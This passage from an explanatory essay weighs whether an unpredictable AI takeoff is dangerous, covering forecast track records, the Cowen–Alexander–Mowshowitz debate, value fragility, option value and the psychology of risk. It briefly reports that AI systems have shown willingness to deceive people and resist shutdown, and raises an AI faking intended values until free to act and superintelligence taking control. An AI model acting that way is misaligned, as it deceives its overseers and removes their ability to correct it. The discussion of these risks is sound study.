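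The programmer Hal Finney questioned the popular idea that people would understand a superintelligence as poorly as insects understand people. He argued that insects predict us fairly well for their own purposes (Finney and colleagues). Butterflies avoid large animals, which protects them from people with nets. Cockroaches and lice thrive near humans. We might likewise be able to predict the parts of a superintelligence's behaviour that matter to us, even if we couldn't understand most of its thoughts.

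Finney is right that prediction doesn't require full understanding. But a butterfly that avoids large animals has no defence against insecticide, because it can't detect it by the signs it uses for other dangers. The predictions we can still make also tend to be very general. Physics rules out travelling faster than light, but it permits both a cure for cancer and a new plague. A family can't work out from the prediction that superintelligence will want electricity whether to expect jobs or a home in ten years.

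Bostrom proposed a more ambitious approach, which was to predict the future by working out what the creators of the first superintelligence will value. He argued that they may be able to influence its values, and that it will then reshape the world to fit those values. This approach would reduce an unlimited list of possible futures to a fairly short one, but it works only if the AI has the values its creators intended, which requires solving alignment first.

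### How forecasts have turned out

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because it contains many specific predictions. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project found that measured progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year compared with the predicted $18 billion. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, but the best model scored 74.5%. It also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead, but the group now estimates the lead at two months at most.

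These grades depend on how they are calculated. Counting every prediction equally would raise the average pace from about 65% to 75%. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace in the group's model but only 0.66 times the pace in its published graph, because the graph contained an error. *AI 2027* has AI go from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, this takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. A later update by the group, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), made its forecasts slightly shorter again.

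A larger sample comes from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which reviews a survey of 421 people. They were mostly early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The table compares some of their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
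| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were fairly good, except for Cybench. The forecasts about money and public opinion were much worse, and wrong in opposite directions. The survey had given people an out-of-date revenue figure, which explains some of the revenue error. But Epoch AI calculates that even from the right starting point, two- to threefold annual growth would have led to at most $19.2 billion, whereas revenue actually grew almost fivefold.

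The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it. One such result doesn't make 30% a bad forecast, but Epoch AI cites another study in which expert biologists and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) greatly underestimated how much AI would help non-experts with biology.

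Forecasts of takeoff itself are much harder to check. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland both worked on *AI 2027*, but they disagree about when takeoff will start and how long it will last. At the time of the AI Futures Project's review, Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding was 2029, and he expected superintelligence about a year later. Lifland's median was in the early 2030s, with about two more years to superintelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and the public on when AGI would arrive and how METR's time horizons would grow in the near term. The time-horizon forecasts will be easier to check, but someone could get those right and still be wrong about AGI.

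Forecasts of how the industry would be organised have had mixed results too. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a forum author's review of a well-known 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, finds three of the essay's main predictions on track, two open and two too early to grade. It finds one clearly wrong, the prediction that open-source models would fade.

This record gives some support to both sides. People who extrapolated trends predicted AI's test scores a year ahead quite well. They did worse on the consequences, even though AI was still below human level and they were looking only one year ahead. But they mostly misjudged the size of the effects, rather than missing strange new kinds of effects. For example, revenue was twice what they expected. None of these forecasts tests Vinge's claim about what happens after superintelligence.

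In the 1998 debate, Michael Lorrey argued that forecasters would never reach Vinge's wall because the singularity was a horizon, which would keep moving away as people became more capable and learned to see further. Vinge agreed that it might look that way to people who had become more than human, but he thought the change would probably be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human for everyone else.

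Lorrey's horizon is more plausible in a gradual takeoff. If people can predict about a year ahead, they could compare their forecasts with events and make new ones several times during a ten-year takeoff. In a six-month takeoff, they would have to rely on forecasts made before it began.

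## Whether unpredictable means dangerous

If nobody can foresee what a sudden takeoff would do, that could be a reason to worry, or a reason to ignore anyone who claims to know it would end badly. The economist Tyler Cowen took the second view on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in March 2023, and other bloggers answered him within days.

### Cowen's two arguments

Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, argues that most living Americans have known only an unusually calm period, with their country dominant abroad and no truly radical change in technology. He thinks AI is ending it. Part of his essay is about what anyone can know:

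1. Nobody has been good at predicting the medium-term or long-term effects of a radical technology, such as fire, printing or fossil fuels.
2. AI is a radical technology.
3. So any specific forecast of its long-term effects, including human extinction, is unlikely to come true.

Cowen calls this attitude "radical agnosticism". He also suspects that long discussions make people too pessimistic, because it is much easier to describe how everything could be destroyed than how a complicated society would hold together.

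The rest of the essay is about what to do:

1. The calm period will end whatever we decide about AI, so we will face radical uncertainty anyway.
2. AI would bring immense benefits and could help us deal with other threats to humanity.
3. If America holds back, it will get the upheaval without the benefits, and China may lead instead.
4. So we should go ahead.

Cowen's main precedent is the printing press. It made the scientific revolution possible and also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, but he thinks anyone replaying history would choose to have it. He still supports work on alignment and has paid for some of it.

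Cowen's doubts about prediction are a fairly good objection to detailed forecasts. Suppose a forecast of doom has nine steps, and each has a 90% chance of being right if the earlier ones are. The whole forecast then has a 39% chance of being right. If each step has an 80% chance instead, the chance for the whole forecast is 13%.

Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, makes a more careful case of this kind. He is uneasy about estimates as high as an 80% chance of doom by 2070, partly because they depend on chains of reasoning with imperfect concepts. He also worries about which arguments people discover and pass on. If a hundred people think about AI and only the three who find a frightening argument publish, readers will see only those three arguments. Sempere still considers the risk important, and objects mainly to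 people who treat it as nearly certain.

But many different scenarios could end in extinction. If there were thirty separate ways for AI to kill everyone, each with a 1% chance of happening first, the total chance would be 30%. Each scenario would be unlikely, as Cowen says, but the danger would still be large. His conclusion about extinction also depends on only a few scenarios ending that way, which he doesn't argue for.

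Cowen also applies his agnosticism unevenly. He expects AI's good effects to considerably outweigh the bad ones, which is itself a long-term forecast about a radical technology.

### Alexander's reply

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reduces Cowen's argument to the claim that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. In this form, the conclusion obviously doesn't follow. Alexander then finds three better versions and tests them on an imaginary 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

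Perhaps Cowen means that things very rarely kill all of humanity, so we should assume that AI won't either. People have made about a hundred major inventions since farming began, and none has killed everyone. Alexander replies that a more intelligent species has followed a less intelligent one about a dozen times, as *Homo erectus* followed *Homo habilis*, and that the older species disappeared each time. The first comparison suggests a risk of about 0% and the second about 100%. Neither is very good evidence, because nobody would be here to count an invention that had killed everyone, and some of the older species may have evolved into the newer ones rather than lost to them.

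The blog post *AI risks* (2023), written during the exchange, uses a simpler test to choose a comparison: whether something harms people on its own or only when people misuse it. Smallpox and hippos are in the first group, and knives and grand pianos are in the second. The post puts AI in the second group because computers had become vastly more capable without ever resisting being switched off. This was reasonable in March 2023 but is now out of date. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists deceiving people and resisting shutdown among the things AI systems have since shown they are willing to do.

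Cowen might instead mean that extinction is only one of many possible outcomes, but the number of outcomes we can imagine doesn't determine how likely extinction is. In Alexander's starship example, the aliens could be scientists, missionaries, or travellers who want to buy uranium and leave. Counting each story as equally likely, 99 such stories and one in which the aliens kill everybody would put the danger at 1%, and inventing more harmless stories would lower that figure without making the starship any safer.

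Or Cowen might think we should ignore a danger until someone proves it. Alexander compares this to what doctors did early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when they found no studies of whether the virus spread between people and told everyone to relax.

Alexander himself estimated a 33% chance that AI would cause human extinction, but he doesn't claim to have derived this from uncertainty. He thinks anyone who gives a number has to make a specific case for it, and that the phrase "distant possibility" lets Cowen avoid making one.

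### Cowen's rejoinder

Cowen called this reply "a gross misrepresentation" in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023). He complained that Alexander had ignored his most important point, that AI was coming anyway, as well as China, historical reasoning and Knightian uncertainty. He added that we can't make AI safer until we have seen more of it.

Cowen is right that his recommendation doesn't depend only on "we can't predict it". It depends mostly on the claim that stopping AI is impossible, which Alexander barely discusses. But our being unable to stop AI wouldn't be evidence of how dangerous it is.

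Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, we don't know the probabilities of the possible outcomes and may not even know what all the outcomes are. This is a reasonable description of superintelligence, but it doesn't support Cowen's conclusion either. Calling extinction a "distant possibility" implies that its probability is low, which we couldn't say if we really couldn't judge the odds.

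The philosopher Justin Weinberg found a similar problem with the comparison to fire and printing. In Daily Nous' *Thinking about Life with AI*, he points out that calling AI as unpredictable as those inventions is "itself a bold prediction". He adds that being uncertain doesn't make speculation pointless. Writers in 1950 who imagined the year 2000 foresaw something like video calls, but they still expected a housewife to do the cleaning. (They also expected her to do it with a hose, since all the furniture would be waterproof.)

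*Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* reports that Cowen later challenged Yudkowsky and others on a podcast to produce a mathematical model of the risk. A model would make their assumptions easier to inspect. But it would need probabilities for events that Cowen says nobody can foresee, so it is hard to see how one could satisfy him.

### Mowshowitz's reply

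Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Cowen about almost every earlier technology, and about the AI tools of 2023. He thought AI more capable than people would be different, for a reason that needs no detailed scenario:

1. Something more intelligent than people, which also runs faster and can copy itself, will end up in control of the future.
2. Most futures that such a thing might choose contain little that people value.
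3. So most outcomes are bad, unless people manage to do something very difficult.

Mowshowitz's argument answers Cowen better than Alexander's reply does, because it covers a whole class of outcomes. He says that someone who saw the first people use fire could have guessed that humans would dominate the Earth and greatly harm other animals. The guess would have been right, even though nobody could have foreseen the steam engine.

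But a radical agnostic can doubt both of his premises. The most intelligent thing around might not always end up in control, and the claim that most of its possible choices would be bad assumes an answer to the question at issue.

Mowshowitz agreed with Cowen that stasis is impossible, but he didn't think this was a reason to go ahead now. Cowen had imagined critics asking whether he would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. Mowshowitz wrote that if everybody had to board some plane eventually, he would spend the time before then working on air safety.

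*If your AGI x-risk estimates are low* (Colbourn, April 2023) describes two main framings in discussions of AGI x-risk. People who think AGI leads to doom by default ask what would save us, while people who think we are fine by default ask what would go wrong. Being uncertain isn't enough to determine which question we should ask.

### The problem of equal odds

It is tempting to settle the matter by giving every possibility the same probability. Philosophers call this the principle of indifference. It works for a die because the six faces are the natural possibilities, but AI has no such obvious list, and the answer depends entirely on how we divide up the outcomes:

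| Possibilities treated as equally likely | Chance that people die out |
| --- | --- |
| People survive, or they don't | 50% |
| 99 stories in which people survive, and one in which they don't | 1% |
| Every possible arrangement of the atoms on Earth | almost 100% |

Alexander rejects the reasoning that leads to 1%, but his own rule for total uncertainty has the same weakness. He says that if we know nothing about whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", we should put the probability that they are at 50%. But suppose bloxors must be exactly one of greeblic, flumish or trask, and we know nothing about any of these words. His rule then gives each option 50%, for a total of 150%, when the probabilities should add up to 100%.

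Mowshowitz's argument is close to the calculation with atoms. He suggests that a true agnostic should notice that most possible arrangements of matter, or most possible minds, contain nothing of value. He is right about the arrangements, but the atoms on Earth won't rearrange themselves at random, so we can learn very little about how likely any arrangement is by counting the possible ones.

The same problem affects questions about speed. Suppose we know only that takeoff will last between one and ten years. If every length is equally likely, the chance that it lasts less than two years is 11%. But we could instead treat every average rate of progress as equally likely, from a tenth of a takeoff per year to a whole one. The chance of a takeoff shorter than two years is then 56%, though we know nothing more than before. Bas van Fraassen and other philosophers have used examples like this to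 argue that indifference alone can't give us probabilities.

If we know nothing about how a sudden takeoff would turn out, we have no more reason to expect a bad outcome than a good one. A good argument for either prediction has to start from something we do know, such as what people need or how companies make AI.

### Whether value is fragile

Our welfare depends on many things at once, and in *Value is Fragile* (2009) Yudkowsky argues that losing just one of them could make the future worthless. A mind with nearly all human values but no sense of boredom might replay a single wonderful experience forever. A mind that valued our feelings but not what they are about might enjoy the feeling of making discoveries and helping friends without doing either. A third might make real discoveries without being conscious, so nobody would enjoy them, although Yudkowsky isn't sure this is possible.

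Surprisingly, he expects a bad future to be dull rather than weird. If AI doesn't inherit human values, he expects something like a universe filled with paperclips. He expects strange beings who pursue goals we couldn't understand if it does inherit them. So he thinks it's hard to predict the details of a bad outcome but not its value.

Large changes could be dangerous because people need many things at once. Suppose a good life depends on 20 conditions, such as breathable air, enough food and some freedom, and each has a 90% chance of surviving a large change. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all 20 survive is only 12%. If each has a 99% chance, it rises to 82%. The argument is therefore strong only if the change is violent enough to put most conditions at serious risk. It is also weaker if the conditions aren't independent. For example, an AI that listened to people's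 complaints would probably protect all of them, because people would complain about losing any of them.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, accepts that leaving out a value altogether could be disastrous, but doubts that AI developers would make this mistake. A person who writes down human values from memory may forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face may forget the nose. But a system that learns faces from a huge number of photographs hardly ever produces one without a nose. Grace thinks that if AI learned our values as well as it has learned faces, it might act on them better than we do.

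Whether a small error is harmless depends on the type of error. Suppose an AI divides 100 units of effort between health and freedom, and people's welfare is the two amounts multiplied together:

| What the AI tries to achieve | Health | Freedom | Welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The right balance | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| A balance slightly too favourable to health | 55 | 45 | 2,475 |
| Health only | 100 | 0 | 0 |
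| The largest total, with health counting 4% more than freedom | 100 | 0 | 0 |

An AI that gets the balance slightly wrong loses 1% of the possible welfare, which supports Grace. One that leaves out freedom loses all of it, as Yudkowsky warns. The last AI is the most worrying because it values both and its weights are nearly right. It only failed to learn that people need some of each, so it puts all its resources into whichever one it weights slightly more.

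That result also depends on how hard the AI pursues its goal. If it made the same mistake but moved only a little way towards health, to 60 and 40, welfare would still be 2,400. Critics of Grace's comparison made a similar point about faces, arguing that she should look at the most face-like image a system could find, which might not look human at all, rather than a typical one. Others replied that nobody uses image generators that way. People might well use superintelligence that way, though, if they told it to make as much money as possible.

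Grace doubts that useful AI would have to pursue goals so relentlessly. She imagines a system that makes Walmart more profitable roughly as a good employee would, without trying to control the world on Walmart's behalf.

Carlsmith concedes more to Yudkowsky. He accepts that pushing slightly wrong values to the extreme would produce a nearly worthless future, and that today's training methods probably can't get values exactly right. But he thinks companies should build AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, instead of AI we would trust to shape the whole future. This leaves more room for error, just as an image classifier may recognise cats in a strange, inhuman way and still be reliable enough to use. Carlsmith, who wrote this shortly before starting a job at Anthropic, still calls it extremely dangerous to depend on the good behaviour of alien minds smarter than us.

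### Whether AI is a random draw

Grace's comparison with faces points to a more general problem with "bad by default", which is that it overlooks how companies shape AI. They train it on what people have written and done, test it, and throw away versions they don't like. A dog breeder can't predict a puppy's exact character, but the puppy is very unlikely to behave like a wolf, because people have been choosing which dogs to breed for thousands of years.

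Selection like this only removes faults that somebody can detect. Grace accepts that an AI might pretend to have the intended values until it was free to act on its own, in which case its real values could be almost anything. No one selects the combined effects of many companies' products either, just as a breeder who chooses friendly dogs doesn't control what happens when every house on the street gets one.

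The Industrial Revolution was a large change that nobody directed, and in the long run it made most people far better off. This is good evidence against the view that large undirected changes are usually bad. Mowshowitz answers that people were correcting the change as it happened. The Earth suits us because human intelligence keeps adjusting it to suit us, with no rival intelligence working against it. For example, a city filled with industrial smoke can pass a clean-air law. If AI becomes better than people at shaping the world, we may lose the ability to make these corrections.

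Lovre, in *Simple argument that AI poses danger*, applies this point to speed:

1. AI will probably change life faster and more dramatically than anything since our species appeared.
2. Rapid, dramatic change is hard to steer, particularly when powerful groups want different things.
3. So the change could turn out very badly for people.

This is a good argument for a modest conclusion. Poorly steered change could also turn out well, and Lovre's premises don't establish how likely a good or bad outcome is. They do give a reason to worry more about a sudden takeoff, which leaves less time to correct mistakes.

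### What it is worth to wait

We can sometimes decide what to do without knowing how likely a bad outcome is, by asking whether we could undo it. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher applied this idea to the development of wild land. A government that leaves a valley alone can still build there later, but if it builds and then learns that the valley was worth more in its natural state, it can't get the valley back. Arrow and Fisher showed that keeping the choice open until more is known has some value of its own, called option value, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

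Suppose that acting now brings either +10 or −20, with even odds, and nobody can reverse it. Waiting costs 2 but may reveal which result to expect:

| Choice | If AI would turn out well | If it would turn out badly | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act now | +10 | −20 | −5 |
| Never act | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, learn the answer, and act only if it is good | +8 | −2 | +3 |
| Wait, learn nothing, and then don't act | −2 | −2 | −2 |

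Waiting turns a bad bet into a good one only because we learn something before deciding, and the news we get has to be fairly reliable. If it is right 80% of the time, acting on good news gains 4 on average. Good news arrives half the time, so the average gain is 2, which only offsets the loss from waiting. If the news were less reliable, never acting would be better than waiting.

Optimists can also have reason to wait. If the chance of a good outcome is 85%, acting now brings +5.5 on average, but waiting for a definite answer brings +6.5. Acting now is better only when that chance is above 90%.

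Cowen objects that we can't make AI safer until we see more progress. If he is right, we learn by going ahead, and waiting teaches us little. Going ahead is a good way to learn when we can reverse the results. Suppose the odds are even again, but a bad outcome scores only −3 because people notice it and switch the system off. Acting now then averages +3.5, slightly more than waiting. But we can't rely on this if the first bad outcome is irreversible. Researchers can also learn something while they wait, by studying existing systems.

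Cowen's other objection is that somebody else will act if we don't. If a rival is certain to go ahead before the news arrives, and the consequences for us are the same whoever acts, waiting brings −7, because waiting loses us 2 and we still get the bad bet. If the rival has only a 50% chance of going ahead, waiting brings −2 on average, which is still better than the −5 from acting now. Acting now is better only if the rival's chance is above 80%, so the objection is weak unless the rival is nearly certain to go ahead.

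A country that fears a rival's AI more than its own would have another reason to act first. Mowshowitz grants that this could be true. He imagines, for example, a 50% chance that America's AI would kill everyone and a 75% chance that China's would. Even then, he says, we should admit that we are accepting a 50% chance of extinction.

### Losses without a limit

The worst result in this example is −20. In a 2009 paper about climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman considered losses with no clear limit. Suppose we have a 1 in 10 chance of losing 10, a 1 in 100 chance of losing 100, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 1,000, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the average loss, so the average grows without limit. If each tenfold increase in the loss made it 100 times less likely, the average loss would be only about 1.1.

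Weitzman argued that ignorance makes the dangerous pattern more likely. We have seen very few extreme events, so we can't be sure how quickly they become rarer as they get worse. If we allow for this doubt, we have to give extreme losses a higher probability than our best guess implies. So if two people agreed on the most likely effect of AI, the less certain one would have more reason to pay for protection. This is probably the strongest argument for treating unpredictability itself as a danger.

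The economist William Nordhaus and other critics replied that the infinite total depends on special assumptions, including that losing everything would be infinitely bad. If we limit how bad anything can be, the total is finite. In the example, a limit of one million makes the average loss 6, and a limit of one trillion makes it 12. The most extreme possibilities still add a lot, but they no longer justify unlimited spending to avoid them.

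Weitzman's reasoning is also hard to apply to AI because the benefits may not have a clear limit either. If gains followed the same pattern as losses, we would have to subtract one infinite total from another, and the answer would be undefined. Most people give losses more weight than equal gains, since doubling their income would help them less than losing all of it would hurt. But someone who values every additional happy life equally might not weigh gains and losses differently, because a superintelligence could make an enormous number of such lives possible.

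### Precaution on both sides

A strict version of the precautionary principle forbids anything that nobody has shown to be safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that every choice, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so the principle forbids all of them. A government that bans an AI system because it might cause a catastrophe hasn't shown that the ban is safe, since the system might have helped to stop a pandemic.

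Precautions can also be dangerous. In the same week as Cowen's exchange with Alexander, Yudkowsky proposed that governments should be willing to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike. On Marginal Revolution, Cowen asked whether this included data centres in Beijing, and whether it would really make extinction less likely. This was a fair question, because an attack on Beijing could start a nuclear war. In an interview shared in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) made the broader complaint that worriers were too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state because of a risk that was far from certain.

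Sunstein's objection defeats the strict rule, but some mistakes are still worse than others. If we delay a safe technology, we can usually still have it later, but we can't recover from extinction. Waiting was valuable in Arrow and Fisher's valley for the same reason.

Delay can also do permanent harm. Emergency powers can outlast the emergency, and a government that had taken control of every large computer might not give it back. For a patient who will die next year without a new treatment, a two-year pause is as irreversible as building over the valley, even though everyone else can still use the treatment when the pause ends.

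## Why people fear what they cannot predict

Most people who worry about AI haven't calculated the value of waiting or added up the possible losses. Their worry has psychological causes as well as reasons, and those causes may be unrelated to whether the danger is real. For example, a passenger may fear flying because of a film she saw as a child, but her plane could still have a faulty engine.

### Unknown odds

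In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg described a simple case in which people avoid uncertainty. He asked people to imagine two urns, one containing 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other containing 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions. Most people choose the urn with known contents when drawing a red ball wins $100, and most of them choose it again when black wins instead.

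No estimate of what is in the unknown urn can explain both choices. Avoiding it when red wins suggests that people expect fewer than 50 red balls, and avoiding it when black wins suggests that they expect fewer than 50 black ones, but the urn has 100 balls in total. People seem to dislike not knowing the odds, even when they have no reason to think the odds are bad.

Ellsberg tried his questions on colleagues and seminar audiences, so he didn't measure how common this preference is in the population. But many of these people knew the theory they were violating. The statistician Leonard Savage, who wrote the axioms that rule out such choices, broke them himself and stood by his answers. Ellsberg called the behaviour "deliberate and orderly" and proposed a rule to explain it. People mix their best estimate with the worst case, and give the worst case more weight when they trust their estimate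 less. Suppose you guess that the unknown urn is half red but only half trust the guess. Your best estimate of the bet is $50 and the worst case is $0, so you value it at $25. You value the same bet on the known urn at $50 because you know its odds.

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa pointed out that if you can choose which colour to bet on, you can choose by tossing a coin. This gives you exactly a 50% chance of winning, whatever the mix in the urn, so paying extra to avoid the unknown urn wastes money.

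Raiffa's coin doesn't help with a takeoff, because people can't choose which outcome will be good for them. Avoiding the unknown urn also makes sense if the person who filled it profits when you lose. Someone who thinks AI companies hide bad news about their models might reasonably assume the worst about whatever those companies haven't disclosed.

### Waiting for a shock

Uncertainty can also be stressful when people know the odds. In *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans*, de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) showed 45 people pictures of rocks and asked them to guess whether a snake was underneath. Every snake came with a painful electric shock to the hand. Over 320 trials with two kinds of rock, the chance of a snake under each kind changed every 26 to 38 trials, so participants had to keep learning. They rated their stress every few trials. The researchers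 also measured sweating (analysed for 37 participants) and pupil size (analysed for 22) throughout.

The researchers distinguished three kinds of uncertainty: about the next outcome, about the odds, and about whether the odds were changing. Stress ratings followed uncertainty about the next outcome most closely. This equals the chance of a shock multiplied by the chance of no shock, which is 0.25 when a shock is 50% likely, 0.09 when it is 90% likely and zero when it is certain. The model therefore predicts more stress from a possible shock than from a certain one. Pupil size and sweating at the start of each trial followed a similar curve, peaking when the chance of a shock was near 50%.

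Other things probably mattered too. Stress also rose with the number of recent shocks, and participants were most likely to guess wrong on the most uncertain trials. *Uncertain Drop vs. Socially Evaluated Cold Pressor*, a 2026 study, reports stronger bodily responses to an uncertain drop than to a standard cold-water stress test, but the two experiences differ in much more than predictability.

Stress in the snake experiment may have been useful. Participants whose stress ratings followed uncertainty more closely also predicted the snakes better, with a correlation of 0.37. This doesn't prove that stress helped them, since paying more attention might explain both.

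This result is hard to apply to AI. People facing a takeoff don't know the odds, and uncertainty about the odds explained stress less well in the experiment. The formula also leaves out how bad the outcome is. If it applied to AI, someone who gave human extinction a 90% chance would feel calmer than someone who gave it 50%. A few people may react that way, but their stress would then be a poor guide to the danger.

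### Dread and unfamiliarity

Unpredictability may not be what frightens people most about new technologies. In *Perception of risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed studies that asked people to rate hazards on characteristics such as how new they were and whether people could control them. In one analysis of 81 hazards and 18 characteristics, two dimensions accounted for most of the differences in the ratings. "Dread" combined lack of control, potential for catastrophe, deadly consequences and an unfair division of risks and benefits. "Unknown" combined newness, poor scientific understanding, and harm that people couldn't see or that took a long time to appear.

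Slovic found that dread predicted how risky ordinary people thought something was, and how strictly they wanted governments to regulate it, better than unfamiliarity did. Superintelligence would probably score high on both. But his results suggest that people would still fear a machine that everybody understood and nobody could switch off, and might not fear a mysterious one that could harm only its owner.

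In one study, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while 15 risk experts ranked it 20th. The experts' judgements closely followed the number of deaths each hazard caused in a year. Annual deaths are a good measure of the risk from cars, but they are little help in judging a technology whose worst accident hasn't happened yet.

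Slovic also noticed that a small accident in an unfamiliar system can alarm people more than a train crash that kills many. This can be reasonable. Suppose a new machine fails either once in 10 uses or once in 1,000, and you consider the two equally likely. If it fails on its first use, there is a 99% chance that you have the worse machine. You learn much less from a train crash, because there have already been enough crashes to know roughly how common they are.

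### What people say about AI

The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in summer 2023, as ChatGPT became famous. In Pew's June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, 50% were more concerned and only 10% were more excited.

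Another Pew report from 2025 compared the public with about 1,000 AI experts. 51% of the public were more concerned than excited about AI, but only 15% of the experts were. We would expect this if fear came from unfamiliarity, though people who are excited about AI are also more likely to make a career of it. But 55% of the public and 57% of the experts wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. So familiarity may reduce concern without making people happier about lacking control.

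In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults on superhuman AI. About 64% said that nobody should develop it at all, or not until someone has proved it safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The poll combined safety and control in one answer, so it can't show which one people care about more.

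AI researchers often take both very good and very bad outcomes seriously. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023, and 68% thought superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly. But 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. Between 38% and 51% of all respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording of the question. That variation suggests that many had no settled estimate.

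### The reasons experts give

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them put automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, participants said it would make other AI risks worse. In 17, they feared "adaptation lag", in which AI develops faster than people can understand or control it. Participants raised the concentration of power in six interviews, and the loss of jobs or human relevance in six.

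Most of these worries are about particular effects of fast progress. One participant, like Vinge, compared the singularity to an event horizon they couldn't see past, but the fear of falling behind was far more common than fear of strangeness.

We can't conclude that 80% of AI researchers consider automated research one of the most urgent risks. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of whom they found through personal contacts and workshops on self-improving AI. People who already thought the subject important were probably more likely to accept. But 16 participants expressed technical doubts about explosive growth, and at least 11 of them must have considered automated research one of the most urgent risks anyway.

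Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of such disagreements in Lex Fridman's podcast, using episodes from 2018 to March 2026. They had language models break the guests' arguments into separate claims, then compare optimists with pessimists on whether AI threatens human existence. The table covers root disagreements, which don't depend on any other disagreement between the same two people:

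| What the claim is about | Share of all claims | Share of root disagreements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure.

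If pessimists just disliked change more than optimists did, we might expect the two sides to argue more about whether a changed world would be good. Guests seem to disagree in this way more often about AI companions, where some accept that a chatbot reduces loneliness but deny that it offers a real relationship. This is some evidence that pessimists don't just dislike change, but it isn't very strong, because Koçak and colleagues studied the reasons people gave in public, and people are good at finding respectable reasons for fears they already have.

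### Hanson's explanation

Robin Hanson thinks that much of the fear of AI is really a fear of change. In *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, he says that four decades of talking about the future have taught him that people are vaguely optimistic until someone describes a particular future in convincing detail. Then they become very uncomfortable. Usually they can dismiss it as science fiction, but ChatGPT made that harder. He argues roughly as follows:

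1. Human values differ greatly between cultures, and have changed at about the same rate as technology and the economy.
2. That rate will probably become more than 50 times as fast in the next century or so.
3. So even without advanced AI, our descendants would soon have values very different from ours, and some of us might live to be in conflict with them.
4. The fear that AI with strange values will replace us is close to a fear of this ordinary future.

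If culture changed 50 times as fast, a decade would bring as much change as the past five centuries. Young people's values could differ from their parents' about as much as ours differ from those of the 1520s. Hanson thinks people would have voted against most past changes if they had understood what was coming, and he worries that a clear view of AI will lead people today to stop progress.

Pew's results fit Hanson's account, since concern rose by 14 points around the time people first saw what ChatGPT could do. But concern would also have risen if ChatGPT had given people good evidence of danger. Hanson adds that most people who replied to him worried far more about AI with strange values than about humans with strange values, and couldn't say much about why. If people mostly fear the future, this difference is hard to explain, because both futures would be unfamiliar. He needs another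 cause, and elsewhere he blames a tendency to treat AIs as a hostile out-group.

One reader replied that he and his friends usually welcome new technology, but fear superhuman AI because more intelligent species have wiped out less intelligent ones. Yudkowsky fits Hanson's explanation even less well, because the future he hopes for is full of strange beings with goals we couldn't understand, while the one he fears is dull.

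In the most careful reply, Carlsmith agrees that people have a terrible record of mistaking "different" for "dangerous", but points out that some differences are dangerous. If Bob likes to murder people and you don't, it isn't prejudice to keep him away from your children. So fearing AI more than future humans is arbitrary only if AI is no more dangerous than they are. Hanson expects AI to have fairly human values because companies will design it for jobs that humans do, and expects the law to restrain it. Carlsmith thinks an AI can do a human job without having human values, and that laws may not protect people once AI has most of the physical power.

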